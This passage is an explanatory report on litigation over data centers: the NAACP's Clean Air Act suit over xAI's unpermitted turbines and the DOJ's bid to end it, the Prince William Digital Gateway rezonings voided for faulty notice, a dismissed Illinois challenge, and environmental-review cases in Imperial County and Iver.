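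The department also explained why the government objected to this particular suit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, declared that Grok was one of only four proprietary models able to support national security work, and one of three suitable for missions on secret and top-secret networks. He said Grok helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury. Mississippi Today reported that Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also backed dismissal. Reeves had written to the department on May 29 that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy.

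The Justice Department tried to end the suit because of military need, but it told the judge that its reasons should not determine the outcome. Under that argument, the government could also end a suit against a refinery or a chemical plant because it thought the permit rules were too strict.

### The NAACP's reply, and the text of the act

The NAACP asked the judge to strike the government's filing. The government replied on July 7 that the request fell far short of the standard for doing so, according to MLex's *US defends right to intervene in NAACP's xAI air pollution lawsuit* (2026). The NAACP also opposed dismissal, arguing in its July brief that the act's text and the common law allow private enforcement and that no court had held otherwise, according to Greenberg Traurig's summary.

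Much of the argument concerns United States ex rel. Polansky, a 2023 Supreme Court decision that let the government dismiss a private suit under the False Claims Act. That law lets private people sue in the government's name over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. The NAACP replied that the Clean Air Act is worded differently. The False Claims Act expressly allows the government to dismiss a suit over the private plaintiff's objection, as the department acknowledged in a footnote, but the Clean Air Act has no such clause.

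The wording of the Clean Air Act mostly favors the NAACP. The official text on govinfo allows "any person" to sue "on his own behalf", subject to listed exceptions. One exception, diligent prosecution, lets the government block a citizen suit, but only if it has first sued the polluter itself. If the government could block a suit without suing anyone, it would have little reason to use this exception. Harvard EELP noted that the department had left this problem largely unexplained.

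The department answered that Congress cannot force the president to prosecute anyone, so diligent prosecution cannot be the government's only way to stop a suit. But the act does not force the government to prosecute, which weakens this answer. Officials can stay out of the case and keep full control over their own enforcement, though not over a case that someone else has brought.

The department's best evidence of what Congress intended comes from a 1970 Senate report on the act. According to the report, a citizen might sue where an agency had chosen not to act, and a court might then dismiss the suit in light of the agency's decision, but that choice was left to the court. The department also quoted a footnote in Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw, a 2000 Supreme Court decision, which noted that the government can intervene to bring its views "to the attention of the court". Both passages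 provide clearer support for the government's right to be heard than for a power to end a suit.

It is also unclear what the government had decided. Enforcement discretion normally means declining to pursue a known violation, but as Greenberg Traurig points out, neither EPA nor Mississippi had required xAI to get a major-source permit for the temporary turbines. The department claimed that EPA had rejected the NAACP's theory about permits, yet EPA's January 2026 rule treats trailer-mounted turbines as potentially stationary. A court may find any EPA decision too weak to stop a citizen suit if it was only informal, and the NAACP could challenge it in court if it was final. EPA told reporters in June that it was not a party to the dispute, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*.

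Kym Meyer, litigation director of the Southern Environmental Law Center, emphasized that the department had not disputed that the turbines lacked permits. In *Community health is at risk as Trump admin defends illegal xAI pollution*, Meyer (2026) described the department's position as a claim that xAI could break the law because the administration said so. This summary is partisan, but the department's theory would apply even if xAI admitted the violations.

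### Private enforcement at the founding

The constitutional dispute is partly about history. The department argued that no one at the founding of the United States could sue for a fine payable only to the Treasury. It accepted that early American law allowed qui tam suits, like those under the False Claims Act today, but said these differ because the private plaintiff keeps a share of the money.

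In an earlier Clean Air Act case, Judge Gregg Costa of the Fifth Circuit traced the citizen-suit provision to English law from before the founding, which let private people enforce laws on the government's behalf. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a progressive legal group, argues in *Access to Justice* that nobody at the founding objected to qui tam suits as a breach of Article II. Unlike citizen-suit plaintiffs, qui tam plaintiffs did not need to have been injured themselves.

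The historical evidence shows that private people have long enforced public laws. It includes no exact match for the Clean Air Act, under which the plaintiff must have suffered an injury but the Treasury collects the fine. How much this matters depends on how closely a court wants a modern law to resemble an old one.

The department also conceded that Congress can let private people sue under civil rights and antitrust laws. It said those laws differ because they offer personal relief, such as back pay or damages. But an injunction against the turbines would also give personal relief to NAACP members who live less than a mile away, so the constitutional objection applies mainly to the penalties. The department still argued that a right to dismiss must cover the entire case, including the request for an injunction.

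### From the September appeal to the October rulings

Judge Brown had scheduled an evidentiary hearing on the preliminary injunction for August 24. In September she still had not ruled in writing on the government's motion. The government appealed on September 18, treating the delay as a "constructive denial" of its request to join.

xAI supported the government in a brief on October 12. It said the judge had announced that she intended to deny intervention and continue with the case in October, Bot Mutiny reports. xAI also told the court that the military was relying on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict, which it did not name. The NAACP had suggested that the government could join on xAI's side or submit its views as a friend of the court. xAI replied that the act did not support this alternative.

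The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case because the district court had not yet ruled, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how the appeals court would decide the main question.

In her written ruling on October 19, Judge Brown allowed the government to intervene, which the act plainly permits, and held that its September appeal was premature. But she found no "fairly possible" reading of the act that would let the government dismiss the suit on its own, and said she did not share the government's serious constitutional doubts. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026) quotes her conclusion that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the act "for whatever reason".

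The judge gave the government until October 23 to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part. The government met the deadline and joined the case as a plaintiff, but its only claim was against its fellow plaintiffs, including the NAACP. According to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), it asked for a declaration that it has the right to dismiss the suit and that the NAACP cannot continue over its objection. The judge had rejected the same argument four days earlier, so the claim is probably useful mainly because the government could appeal a decision on it.

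On October 30, Judge Brown ruled on xAI's broader argument that the citizen-suit provision is unconstitutional even if the government does not object to a suit, because only the executive branch can enforce federal law. xAI also invoked the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits Congress's ability to hand government power to private parties.

Judge Brown rejected both arguments in the same ruling that held the turbines are not mobile sources. She reasoned that citizen-suit plaintiffs do not exercise the government's executive power, because they sue in their own name and seek penalties "that redress harm to themselves" (quoted by Stan).

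Judge Brown's reasoning depends partly on Laidlaw, in which the Supreme Court held that a fine paid to the Treasury can remedy a neighbor's injury because it deters the polluter from repeating the violation. The department accepted that Laidlaw binds the district court but reserved the right to argue on appeal that the Supreme Court decided it wrongly. If the Court overruled Laidlaw, her reasoning on penalties would lose much of its support, but her reasoning on an injunction would lose much less.

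As of early December 2026, the government's claim against the NAACP apparently remains undecided.

### The prospects on appeal

The government could raise its argument again after a final judgment, and perhaps sooner. If Judge Brown grants a preliminary injunction, xAI can appeal immediately, and the Fifth Circuit could then consider whether the suit should be allowed.

The Fifth Circuit's judges split on a related question in 2024, in a citizen suit over pollution from an ExxonMobil complex in Texas. The full court of 17 judges upheld a $14.25 million penalty after about fifteen years of litigation, as described in Beveridge & Diamond's *Preparing for Environmental Citizen Suits in the Gulf Coast Region*. ExxonMobil asked the Supreme Court to overrule Laidlaw on penalties, but on June 30, 2025, the Court declined to hear the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case summary,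 *ExxonMobil v. Environment Texas Citizen Lobby*.

In that case, eight judges warned that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role as prosecutor. Seven others rejected this constitutional concern, and one of their three reasons was that the government supported the suit. The government is trying to end the xAI suit, so the NAACP cannot assume that all seven would side with it.

The Supreme Court is also hard to predict. In Polansky, Justice Thomas questioned whether private people can constitutionally pursue claims that belong to the government. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Barrett, raised a similar concern. But Polansky concerned suits in the government's name, and Judge Brown's reasoning depends on the NAACP suing in its own name. Greenberg Traurig thought a narrow ruling on the act's wording was more likely than a sweeping constitutional one.

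### What a government win would do to citizen suits

If the appeals court accepted the department's reading of the act, private groups could still bring citizen suits, but the government could end any it opposed. If the court accepted xAI's broader argument, private groups could lose the right to bring such suits even when the government had no objection.

Either result could extend to other laws. In *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond warns that the department's logic could also apply to the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the main federal laws on hazardous waste. Private groups and local governments have brought thousands of citizen suits, with billions of dollars in fines and settlements. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, has already made a related constitutional argument in a separate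 Clean Water Act case in Tennessee.

E&E News' *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases* reported that the department's theory could extend to antitrust and civil rights laws. That seems less likely under the department's own reasoning, which distinguished those laws by their personal remedies. The theory's practical reach in environmental law is already large, since the Clean Air Act covers tens of thousands of industrial facilities, according to John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council in E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*.

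Among lawsuits against data centers, the clearest loss would be those over unpermitted turbines, where a state agency has approved the equipment and EPA has not intervened. The threatened Clean Water Act suit over sediment from a Georgia campus could also become vulnerable. Zoning cases and challenges under state environmental-review laws would continue because they do not depend on a federal citizen-suit provision.

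If the government could veto citizen suits, a developer facing one could ask it to end the case. The developer might also delay filing an answer, because the rule that the department used allows dismissal without the judge's permission only until an answer is filed. Community groups would have to judge whether a case could survive federal opposition before spending money on experts. Because the administration supports AI, such opposition would be a serious risk for almost any suit against a large American AI company.

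### Military use and the injunction

The national-security argument could help xAI even if the government never gets its veto, because a court weighs hardship and the public interest when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction. Judge Brown must apply a similar test before making an injunction permanent, so xAI could lose on liability and still keep some turbines running.

The Supreme Court gave military needs great weight in Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council in 2008. Lower courts had restricted the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it could harm whales and other marine mammals. The Court lifted the restrictions the Navy challenged, holding that the need for realistic training outweighed the environmental interests.

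The comparison is useful to xAI but imperfect. The Navy was the defendant in Winter and ran the exercises itself, while xAI is a private supplier with many other customers. Stanley counted at least two other models that could support missions on classified networks, but also said that the government version of Grok has features no other leading model offers. The department gave no figure in its memorandum for how much of the Southaven plant's power the military needs.

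That figure could determine the terms of an injunction. Stanley's concern covers both running the government version of Grok and improving it. Running an existing model for one customer probably takes much less computing than training its successors, so the judge could exempt enough turbines for current military use and shut down the rest. She could also exempt the turbines that already have catalytic controls. Either option would reduce pollution sooner than the state's retirement schedule while leaving the military some protection.

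The military argument has little bearing on penalties, because penalties would not cut off any power. The Article II argument is strongest against penalties and weaker against an injunction. If a court accepted both arguments, the NAACP could obtain very little even if it proved that xAI broke the law.

The military argument should weaken as xAI's permanent plant comes into service, because shutting down the remaining temporary turbines would then threaten less of Grok's power supply.

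## The Prince William Digital Gateway, cancelled after a faulty public notice

The Prince William Digital Gateway was a plan to build as many as 37 data centers beside a Civil War battlefield in Northern Virginia. The county approved the necessary rezonings in December 2023. Two groups of opponents sued, and the courts declared the rezonings void from the start because the county had not advertised the hearing properly. The last developer gave up on July 2, 2026. No court ruled on whether data centers belonged on the site, and the county remained free to approve the project again.

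### The project and its power demand

The site lay along Pageland Lane near Gainesville, in a narrow corridor between Manassas National Battlefield Park and a state forest. Most accounts give its size as about 2,100 acres, although the three rezonings covered only 1,760. Compass Datacenters planned 11.5 million square feet of floor space on 884 acres. QTS, a developer owned by the investment firm Blackstone, planned another 10.7 million on two tracts to the north and south. Kraft reported in *What’s next for the Digital Gateway data center appeal* that the finished campus would have been the largest in the world.

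The best available estimate of the project's power demand is 3 to 6 GW, from Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that supported the plaintiffs in court. She also said the project plans showed 14 substations, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). The council had a reason to stress the project's size, but *QTS walks away from 2,100-acre Digital Gateway project in Northern Virgina* (2026), from the trade publication w.media, gives a maximum of 5 GW, which is within Bolthouse's range.

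Even 3 GW is more than twice the computing power of Colossus 2, though the Virginia estimate probably includes cooling and the Colossus figure does not. These numbers are for the finished campus. One neighbor, who had run data centers for the US Army, expected construction to take 10 to 15 years.

The idea came from landowners who wanted to sell to data center developers and approached members of the county board in late 2020. Ann Wheeler, who chaired the board when it approved the project, saw it as a way to make the county less dependent on taxes from homes. In November 2022 the board amended the county's comprehensive plan, its long-term guide to land use, to favor data centers in the corridor. The developers still needed rezonings, because the land was zoned for farming.

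Residents also sued over the plan amendment, arguing that the supervisors had a duty to "listen to and consider" what people said at the hearing. The Virginia Court of Appeals ruled against them on July 22, 2025, weeks before a trial judge ruled for them on the rezonings, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Virginia Appeals Court upholds block on Prince William Digital Gateway project* (2026).

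### What the county had to publish, and what it did

In December 2023 the county had to follow two overlapping sets of rules before it could vote on a rezoning. State law required:

- two newspaper ads, with at least six days between them;
- a first ad no more than 14 days before the vote;
- either the full text of the proposed ordinance in the ad, or the name of a place where people could examine it.

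The county's zoning ordinance also required at least five days between the second ad and the hearing. The state had dropped that requirement in July 2023, but the county had not yet updated its ordinance.

The board scheduled the hearing for December 12 and planned to run ads in *The Washington Post* on November 28 and December 5, which would have met the timing rules. On November 20 the board's clerk emailed the ad to the newspaper, which replied that it needed confirmation by 3 p.m. the next day. The clerk did not respond, and the November 28 ad never ran.

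| Date in 2023 | What happened | Legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| November 28 | The planned first ad did not run | The county had to find new dates |
| December 2 | An ad ran | Nobody could yet read the draft ordinances |
| December 5 | An ad ran | The drafts were still unavailable, and only three days had passed since the last ad |
| December 7 | The clerk received the drafts | Two of the three ads had already run |
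| December 9 | An ad ran | The hearing was only three days away |
| December 12–13 | The board held the hearing and voted | |

By December 2 the county could no longer comply without moving the hearing, because waiting six days between ads and five more before the hearing would have pushed it to December 13 at the earliest. The drafts were also missing. On December 4 a woman took the December 2 ad to the clerk's office and asked to see the documents it mentioned. The staff told her the documents would not be available until December 7.

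The supervisors knew about the risk. On December 11 a lawyer for some opponents wrote to the board about the ads and threatened to sue. The hearing began with a closed session on "probable litigation". Supervisor Robert Weir then moved to postpone the hearing until the county had given proper notice, but his motion failed 5 to 3.

The board then heard more than 17 hours of public comment. The county's staff and its planning commission had recommended rejecting the rezonings, and the staff said they had not had time to check changes the developers submitted overnight. Weir's motion to deny the applications failed on a tie. The board approved them 4 to 3, with one abstention, 27 hours after the meeting began.

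### Why the rezonings were void

On March 31, 2026, the appeals court rejected all of the county's and the developers' defenses in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley*. Judge Raphael (2026) wrote the opinion.

They relied first on a Virginia rule that excuses a locality if it submits a correct and timely request and the newspaper fails to publish it. Two judges of the same county court had disagreed about whether this rule applied. Judge Tracy Hudson, working from the documents alone, blamed the newspaper, while Judge Kimberly Irving heard evidence at trial and blamed the county because the clerk had not confirmed the order. The appeals court accepted Irving's finding and held that the rule applies only when the newspaper is at fault.

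The county also argued that an ad only has to list where the draft will eventually be available. Judge Raphael replied that people must be able to read the draft when the ad appears. Otherwise, he wrote, a board could keep a proposal from the public until the day before the meeting. The developers' applications had been available online and at the planning office throughout, but the ads listed the clerk's office as the place to read the draft ordinances.

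The defendants' best argument was that state law requires "at least" two ads, so the court could count the December 2 and December 9 ads and ignore the one in between. Judge Raphael saw some logic in this, since a county should not lose for advertising too often. But the December 9 ad ran too close to the hearing under the county's own ordinance, and the December 2 ad still failed because the drafts were not ready.

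These errors were modest, and hundreds of people still attended the hearing. The consequence was severe because Virginia's Supreme Court has held since at least 1983 that a local board has authority to act on a zoning proposal only if it follows the steps set by the legislature. If the board skips a step, its vote is void ab initio, meaning it never had legal effect.

Judge Raphael acknowledged that missing a deadline by one day could undo months of planning. The legislature had required only substantial compliance for closing minor roads, but it chose exact rules for zoning. The courts had applied those rules before the data center dispute. In 2005, after more than 200 lawsuits challenged Loudoun County's zoning revisions, the state Supreme Court found a defect in the ads for those revisions.

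FXBG Advance's *Digital Gateway lawsuit dismissed in Prince William Circuit Court* quotes the county's lawyer on the usual standard for zoning decisions: "if there is any evidence of reasonableness, then it is to be upheld". Under that standard, the opponents would have struggled to show that the board was wrong to allow data centers near a battlefield. To prove the notice claim, however, they needed only the dates of the ads and the clerk's testimony.

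Virginia removed the six-day gap in 2025, according to Williams Mullen's *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), and now requires only that the second ad run at least five days before the hearing. The ads of December 2 and 5 would probably have met the current timing rules, but they would still have failed because nobody could read the drafts.

Developers can sometimes protect themselves by building early, because Virginia's vested rights doctrine protects owners who have relied on an official approval. The doctrine can apply even if the original zoning was void from the start, according to *Court of Appeals Confirms Vested Rights Doctrine in Virginia*, an analysis by McGuireWoods, which also represented QTS's affiliates in this case. But the plaintiffs sued within Virginia's 30-day limit, and the developers had no data centers on the site. After the trial, court orders barred the developers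 from construction or any other work that disturbed the land.

### Who could sue

Under Virginia law, a person who does not own the rezoned land can challenge a rezoning only if they own or occupy property in or close to the area and face a particular harm that the general public does not.

The Oak Valley Homeowners Association and 11 other landowners brought one of the two suits. Their evidence included testimony from Cameron Rohrer, who lives 130 feet from the Compass site and relies on a well. His wife teaches their six children at home, and he said constant noise would disrupt their lives. Another neighbor keeps 25 beehives and worried about light and vibration. A third owns two polo horses that are sensitive to noise. The developers had promised to limit noise to 60 decibels by day and 55 at night, but the limits did not cover construction or emergency generators.

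Judge Irving treated the three rezonings as one project, so anyone who lived near part of it could challenge the whole. The appeals court called this a mistake, because the board had passed three separate ordinances. It then checked each ordinance and found that at least one neighbor had standing to challenge it. For QTS's southern tract, only Stephanie Chartrand, who lives 986 feet away, had standing.

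Chartrand had known about the hearing and spoken at it, which nearly defeated her claim. Under Virginia law, people who know about a hearing, or take an active part in it, cannot complain that they did not receive written notice. Judge Irving thought this also prevented them from complaining about the newspaper ads. She voided the rezonings because three other plaintiffs had not known about the hearing, but none of those three lived near the southern tract.

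Judge Raphael instead read the exception as covering only the letters that a county must send to affected and neighboring owners. He reasoned that newspaper ads protect the whole public, so a neighbor with standing can enforce the advertising rules even after attending the hearing. Without this reading, the southern rezoning, for 3.7 million square feet, might have survived.

The American Battlefield Trust, a nonprofit that preserves battlefields, never had to prove its standing at trial. It sued on January 12, 2024, together with nine local residents. Judge Hudson found on October 31, 2024, that they had alleged enough to establish standing, but he dismissed their case on other grounds. The appeals court reversed the dismissal but did not send the case back for trial, because the homeowners' victory had already given the Trust what it wanted. According to the Trust's president, David Duncan,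 part of the proposed development was on land that the National Park Service defines as core battlefield. The courts did not decide whether harm to a battlefield is enough for a preservation group to sue.

### From the trial to QTS's withdrawal

Both suits began in January 2024. The homeowners' case went to a five-day trial in June 2025, and Judge Irving ruled in August that all three rezonings were void. The county, Compass and QTS appealed. A three-judge panel unanimously upheld her decision on March 31, 2026.

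On April 14, the county's supervisors voted unanimously not to appeal to the Virginia Supreme Court (Boleman, 2026, *Prince William County data center rezoning is void ab initio*). The county had by then spent $1.72 million on the litigation (The Washington Times, 2026). Compass ended its appeal on April 28, but QTS filed a petition on April 30, the deadline.

On July 2, QTS withdrew the petition and announced that it was cancelling the project, Potomac Local News reported. The withdrawal left the appeals court's ruling in force. The American Battlefield Trust announced a victory for the preservation movement. QTS stressed that the region would lose tens of billions of dollars in investment, among other things, and said it would keep investing elsewhere in Virginia.

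### Why the county did not vote again

The error was easy to correct. The missing ad would have cost $7,509. By 2026 the state had relaxed its timing rules, and the county had rewritten its ordinance to match. The developers could have asked the county for a properly advertised hearing, but a majority of the board would have had to vote for the project again.

In 2023, Wheeler cast the deciding vote for the rezonings in the last weeks of her term, after losing that year's election to Deshundra Jefferson, a critic of data centers. One supervisor suggested at the hearing that the board was rushing so that Wheeler could still vote. The board could have held a correctly advertised hearing before the end of the year, but only from about December 19. Judge Raphael noted that it was unclear whether the board would have approved the project later.

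Jefferson took over in January 2024, but the county continued to defend the rezonings for more than two years, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. withdraws from Digital Gateway lawsuit, reversing course from 2023* (2026). A county can have reasons to defend past decisions in court that its current board dislikes, such as avoiding a precedent that puts other approvals at risk. Its unanimous withdrawal in April 2026 might have reflected the legal bills as much as opposition to the project.

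A vote on another project is better evidence. On July 7, 2026, five days after QTS withdrew, the board unanimously rejected a plan amendment for a nearly 2,000-acre data center project, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). A board that took this position was unlikely to approve the Digital Gateway. Betsy Merritt, a lawyer at the National Trust for Historic Preservation, told *Northern Virginia Magazine* that public opposition, and officials' respect for it, had ultimately killed the Digital Gateway. Her organization supported the plaintiffs, but the board's votes are consistent with her explanation.

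The supervisors could also afford to refuse. Without the Digital Gateway, the county's fiscal 2027 budget still projects about $550 million in data center revenue, up from about $65 million in fiscal 2020, according to Wheeler.

Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that Compass's decision to leave also took into account Virginia's continuing dispute over how generous tax incentives for data centers should be. That dispute may explain why Compass left when QTS was still willing to appeal. It cannot explain why the Digital Gateway in particular failed, because less generous incentives would make any Virginia project less attractive.

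Waiting was expensive for QTS, and the reward was uncertain. The state Supreme Court could choose whether to hear the appeal and had no deadline to decide, and construction could not begin in the meantime. Even a win might not have ended the litigation, because the trial judge had dismissed six other claims by the homeowners without deciding them.

The delay also led some landowners to want to leave their contracts to sell to QTS. One was Mary Ann Ghadban, an early supporter of the project, whose lawsuit accused QTS of completing a purchase from one family while leaving other sellers waiting. QTS sued the owners in turn, arguing that the contracts were binding. In June 2026 a court paused a landowner suit until the Virginia Supreme Court had dealt with the rezonings, according to Potomac Local News' *Pageland Lane Suit Against QTS Developer Paused* (2026).

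The change on the board probably mattered most. A board that wanted the project could have fixed the defect within a few months, before the cost of waiting grew much more. But the change would have mattered much less without the lawsuits, because the 2023 rezonings would have remained valid whoever sat on the board, and Compass and QTS could have started building.

### A challenge that failed in Illinois

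Procedural claims against data centers often fail. In Sangamon County, Illinois, the county board voted 17 to 10 on April 7, 2026, to let the developer CyrusOne build a data center campus on about 280 acres of farmland in Talkington Township. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics put the campus's capacity at 600 MW. The board had postponed the decision in March after hours of public comment. About 700 people attended the April meeting, and a slight majority appeared to support the project, according to Sangamon Reporter's *County Board Approves Data Center Zoning*.

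Several people who live within about a mile of the site sued on July 6. They claimed that the county had wrongly dated its resolution March 23 instead of April 7, Illinois Times reported. They also argued that the county should not have allowed a data center on farmland without knowing how it would affect nearby farms and homes. The county's lawyers replied that the county could "value economic development more than the potential for a little bit of pollution" (Raju, 2026, *Judge weighs data center lawsuit’s future*).

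Judge Adam Giganti dismissed the case on November 6, before trial and with prejudice. He found that the county had followed an open process, according to WLDS's *Sangamon County data center lawsuit dismissed* (2026). He also emphasized the board's authority over zoning, public health and building safety.

Prince William County's mistakes came before the vote and kept people from reading the proposal in time. The Sangamon residents, by contrast, complained about a wrong date on a document that recorded a public vote, an error that does not prevent anyone from taking part in a hearing. Their concerns about farms and homes were about whether the decision was wise, not the procedure.

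Virginia's strict rule also made a difference. If a county broke the advertising rules, a Virginia court does not consider whether the hearing was open and fair overall, whereas Judge Giganti relied on the openness of the process. Virginia also requires notice claims to be filed within 30 days of the vote, so the Sangamon residents, who sued after 90 days, would have been too late there.

If the Sangamon residents had won their argument about the misdated resolution, CyrusOne would probably have been delayed only briefly. The board had approved the project by seven votes a few months earlier, so it could have corrected the date and voted again.

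## Approvals challenged for lacking an environmental review

A skipped environmental review can take a year or more to complete, whereas a county can rerun a faulty newspaper ad in a few weeks. Opponents of data centers in Imperial County, California, and in Iver, a village west of London, both claimed that officials had approved a project without studying its effects. Federal review seldom applies to private data centers, so the California plaintiffs relied on state law. A judge overturned the approval on September 9, 2026. In England, the government admitted a serious error, but the developer appears to have kept its project by agreeing to binding commitments, without the full assessment opponents wanted.

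### A large project that needed only small permits

Developer and lawyer Sebastian Rucci's company, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, plans a 330 MW data center of about 950,000 square feet next to the city of Imperial. It would be the largest in California, according to a Courthouse News report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026). The county's notice, *Lot Merger #00191 and vacation of Leimgruber Road* (2026), describes a 75-acre site with a substation, battery storage and backup generators that burn natural gas. The public broadcaster KPBS (2026) reported in January that the valley already has frequent power outages and that local officials often urge its 180,000 residents to save water.

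A 2017 county ordinance allows data centers in industrial zones "by right", so the owner needs no special permit for that use. The company still needed approval to grade the land, merge five parcels and absorb a road into the site. It had designed the project to fit the zoning and so avoid a lengthy study under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), according to KPBS's *Imperial County supervisors clear path for massive data center complex* (2026). The county approved the grading application, with conditions, on November 3, 2025, and treated it as exempt from CEQA.

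The City of Imperial sued in early December. Later that month, the county planning commission voted 5–2 for the lot merger, one vote short of the six needed (Imperial County, 2026). The company appealed to the Board of Supervisors, which approved the merger and the road closure on April 7, 2026. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued in May, arguing that approving the project in pieces could hide its true impact (KPBS, *Sierra Club sues Imperial County over approval of massive data center complex*, 2026).

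### Judgment or a checklist

CEQA covers "discretionary" approvals, in which officials can use judgment about whether to allow a project or what conditions to attach. It exempts "ministerial" approvals, in which an official checks the application against fixed rules and must approve it if it complies. An ordinary building permit is usually ministerial. These approvals are exempt because a study would achieve little if officials had no power to act on its findings.

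Many permits fall between these two types. In a 2020 case about well permits in Stanislaus County, the California Supreme Court asked whether the agency had authority to shape the project in response to environmental concerns.

Judge L. Brooks Anderholt found that Imperial County had discretion over the grading permit. Its code lets the county engineer attach conditions to such a permit, deny it or refer it to the supervisors. The judge treated the grading, the merger and the road closure as parts of one project. Under state guidelines, an approval that mixes ministerial and discretionary elements counts as discretionary, so the county could not exempt the data center one permit at a time. "Before classifying individual permits, the agency must identify the CEQA project," he wrote (quoted by Bot Mutiny). Suzuki summarized the ruling in *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center,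 orders environmental review* (2026) as finding that the county had illegally shielded the complex from review.

The developer had tried to change the judge's mind after his tentative decision on August 31. Its filing, *Real Parties in Interest’s Objections to Tentative Decision*, points out that the grading code's four tests concern farmland, drainage pipes, the water table and slopes, and that none of them lets the county require a smaller or quieter data center, or one that uses less water. The company also cites a 2017 appeals decision that an erosion-control permit in Sonoma County was ministerial, even though the same ordinance gave officials discretion in other situations.

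This argument is serious because much of the ruling depends on the grading approval. According to the developer, the tentative decision did not find that the merger or the road closure was discretionary on its own. If a higher court held that all three approvals were ministerial, the county might have no duty to study the project. The plaintiffs, the Sierra Club and the City of Imperial, replied in a joint filing that the county had discretion over the project and used it. CEQA could also apply through a separate city decision. The city says in its petition that it has received a request to supply the data center with reclaimed water, and that it would have to use its own discretion to decide on the request.

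It was unclear in early December 2026 whether the developer had appealed. California allows 60 days to appeal after formal notice of a judgment, or 180 days after the judgment is entered if nobody serves notice. An appeals court would review the county's decision without deferring to Judge Anderholt. The county did not join the developer's objections.

### What the California review involves

In a tentative decision, the judge called for a single environmental impact report on the whole complex and barred the county from processing its permits any other way. The judge found evidence of possible harm from the project's demand for electricity and cooling water, its emissions, its batteries and its contribution to growth in the area. The local water and power utility, the air district and the state's toxic substances regulator must have a chance to comment.

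State guidelines give agencies 30 days to comment on the scope of a report, and the public normally gets 45 days to comment on the draft. The county should finish within a year of accepting a complete application, with one possible 90-day extension. Even if the county had started right after the ruling, the review could have taken until autumn 2027, and contested reviews often take longer.

A court can also reject a finished environmental report. On August 11, 2026, a state appeals court faulted Imperial County's report on a geothermal and lithium project near the Salton Sea, according to the legal blog CEQA Developments. The court found no substantial evidence that the Imperial Irrigation District, the local utility, could supply enough water for 50 years. It also found that the report did not adequately discuss what the project would do if the government cut deliveries from the Colorado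 River. Rucci's company wants water from the same river and sued the same utility for it in June, so the water chapter of its own report will need particular care.

If the report finds significant effects, the county must adopt feasible measures to reduce them. It can still approve a project with serious remaining effects if it explains in writing why the benefits outweigh them. The developer's promises would probably become enforceable. The company claims to have cut its gas generators from 132 to 20, but the plaintiffs answered that the record does not support this claim and that nothing binds the company to it. An approval based on the report could make 20 generators a legal limit.

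However, CEQA does not give a county new powers. The county can require only the changes that its other laws allow, so a narrow reading of the grading code could limit what the review achieves even if the ruling stands.

County politics could also change while the county works on the report. In April 2026, organizers were collecting signatures for the recall of two supervisors and for a possible ballot measure to ban data centers on county land. A long review exposes this project to the same risk as the Prince William Digital Gateway, which never got a second vote after its opponents gained influence on that county's board.

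### The approval at Iver

Greystoke Land and Altrad UK applied in March 2024 to build a 90 MW data center on a former landfill at Woodlands Park, in the protected Green Belt around London. The government had rejected a 147 MW version of the project in 2023. Buckinghamshire Council refused permission for the new version, and the national government took over the developers' appeal. Housing minister Matthew Pennycook granted outline permission on July 9, 2025, on behalf of Angela Rayner, then the secretary of state. In its decision letter, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (2025) accepted an estimate that the area around Slough would need another 2,486 MW of data center capacity between 2024 and 2029.

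Planning permission in England involves judgment, so the California distinction does not apply. Business Quarter's *Data centre planning faces emissions challenge* (2026) explains that officials "screen" a qualifying project by considering its characteristics, location and potential impacts. They require a full environmental impact assessment only if significant effects are likely. At Iver, the government's planning inspectorate concluded that significant effects were not likely, and the minister agreed.

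Foxglove, a nonprofit that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and Global Action Plan, an environmental charity, challenged the decision in August 2025. They said the decision ignored the data center's demand for electricity and water and failed to consider its climate impact properly, according to their law firm, Leigh Day (2025). Another law firm, Burges Salmon, describes the case as the UK's first legal challenge to a data center that already had permission.

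### What the government conceded

On January 19, 2026, three days before a court hearing, the government said in a letter that the High Court should quash the permission. Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over “serious logical error” in data centre approval* quotes the letter. The inspectorate had decided against a full assessment partly because the developers promised to reduce the project's effects, for example by following an industry pact on low-carbon energy. But the permission did not legally require all of these measures.

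The government argued in September 2025 that officials could impose the missing measures later, when they approved the detailed design. It abandoned this position after a Supreme Court decision in another planning case, CG Fry. It then accepted that officials who relied on a promise in order to avoid an assessment had to make the promise binding.

The concession was narrower than some public statements about it. The government made no admission about whether the screening had to cover emissions from running the computers, which is the most important climate question for the industry. Leigh Day, however, said the government had accepted that officials must assess a data center's climate effects before they decide.

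Greystoke kept defending the planning permission. At the hearing on January 22, Judge Sir Peter Lane let the claim proceed (Parke, *Government concedes it wrongly granted planning permission for Iver data centre*, 2026). He allowed it on all grounds, according to Leigh Day's *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026). At that stage, an English judge decides only whether a claim is arguable. The law firm Gowling WLG expected the court to quash the planning permission by consent, which would have sent the decision back to the government.

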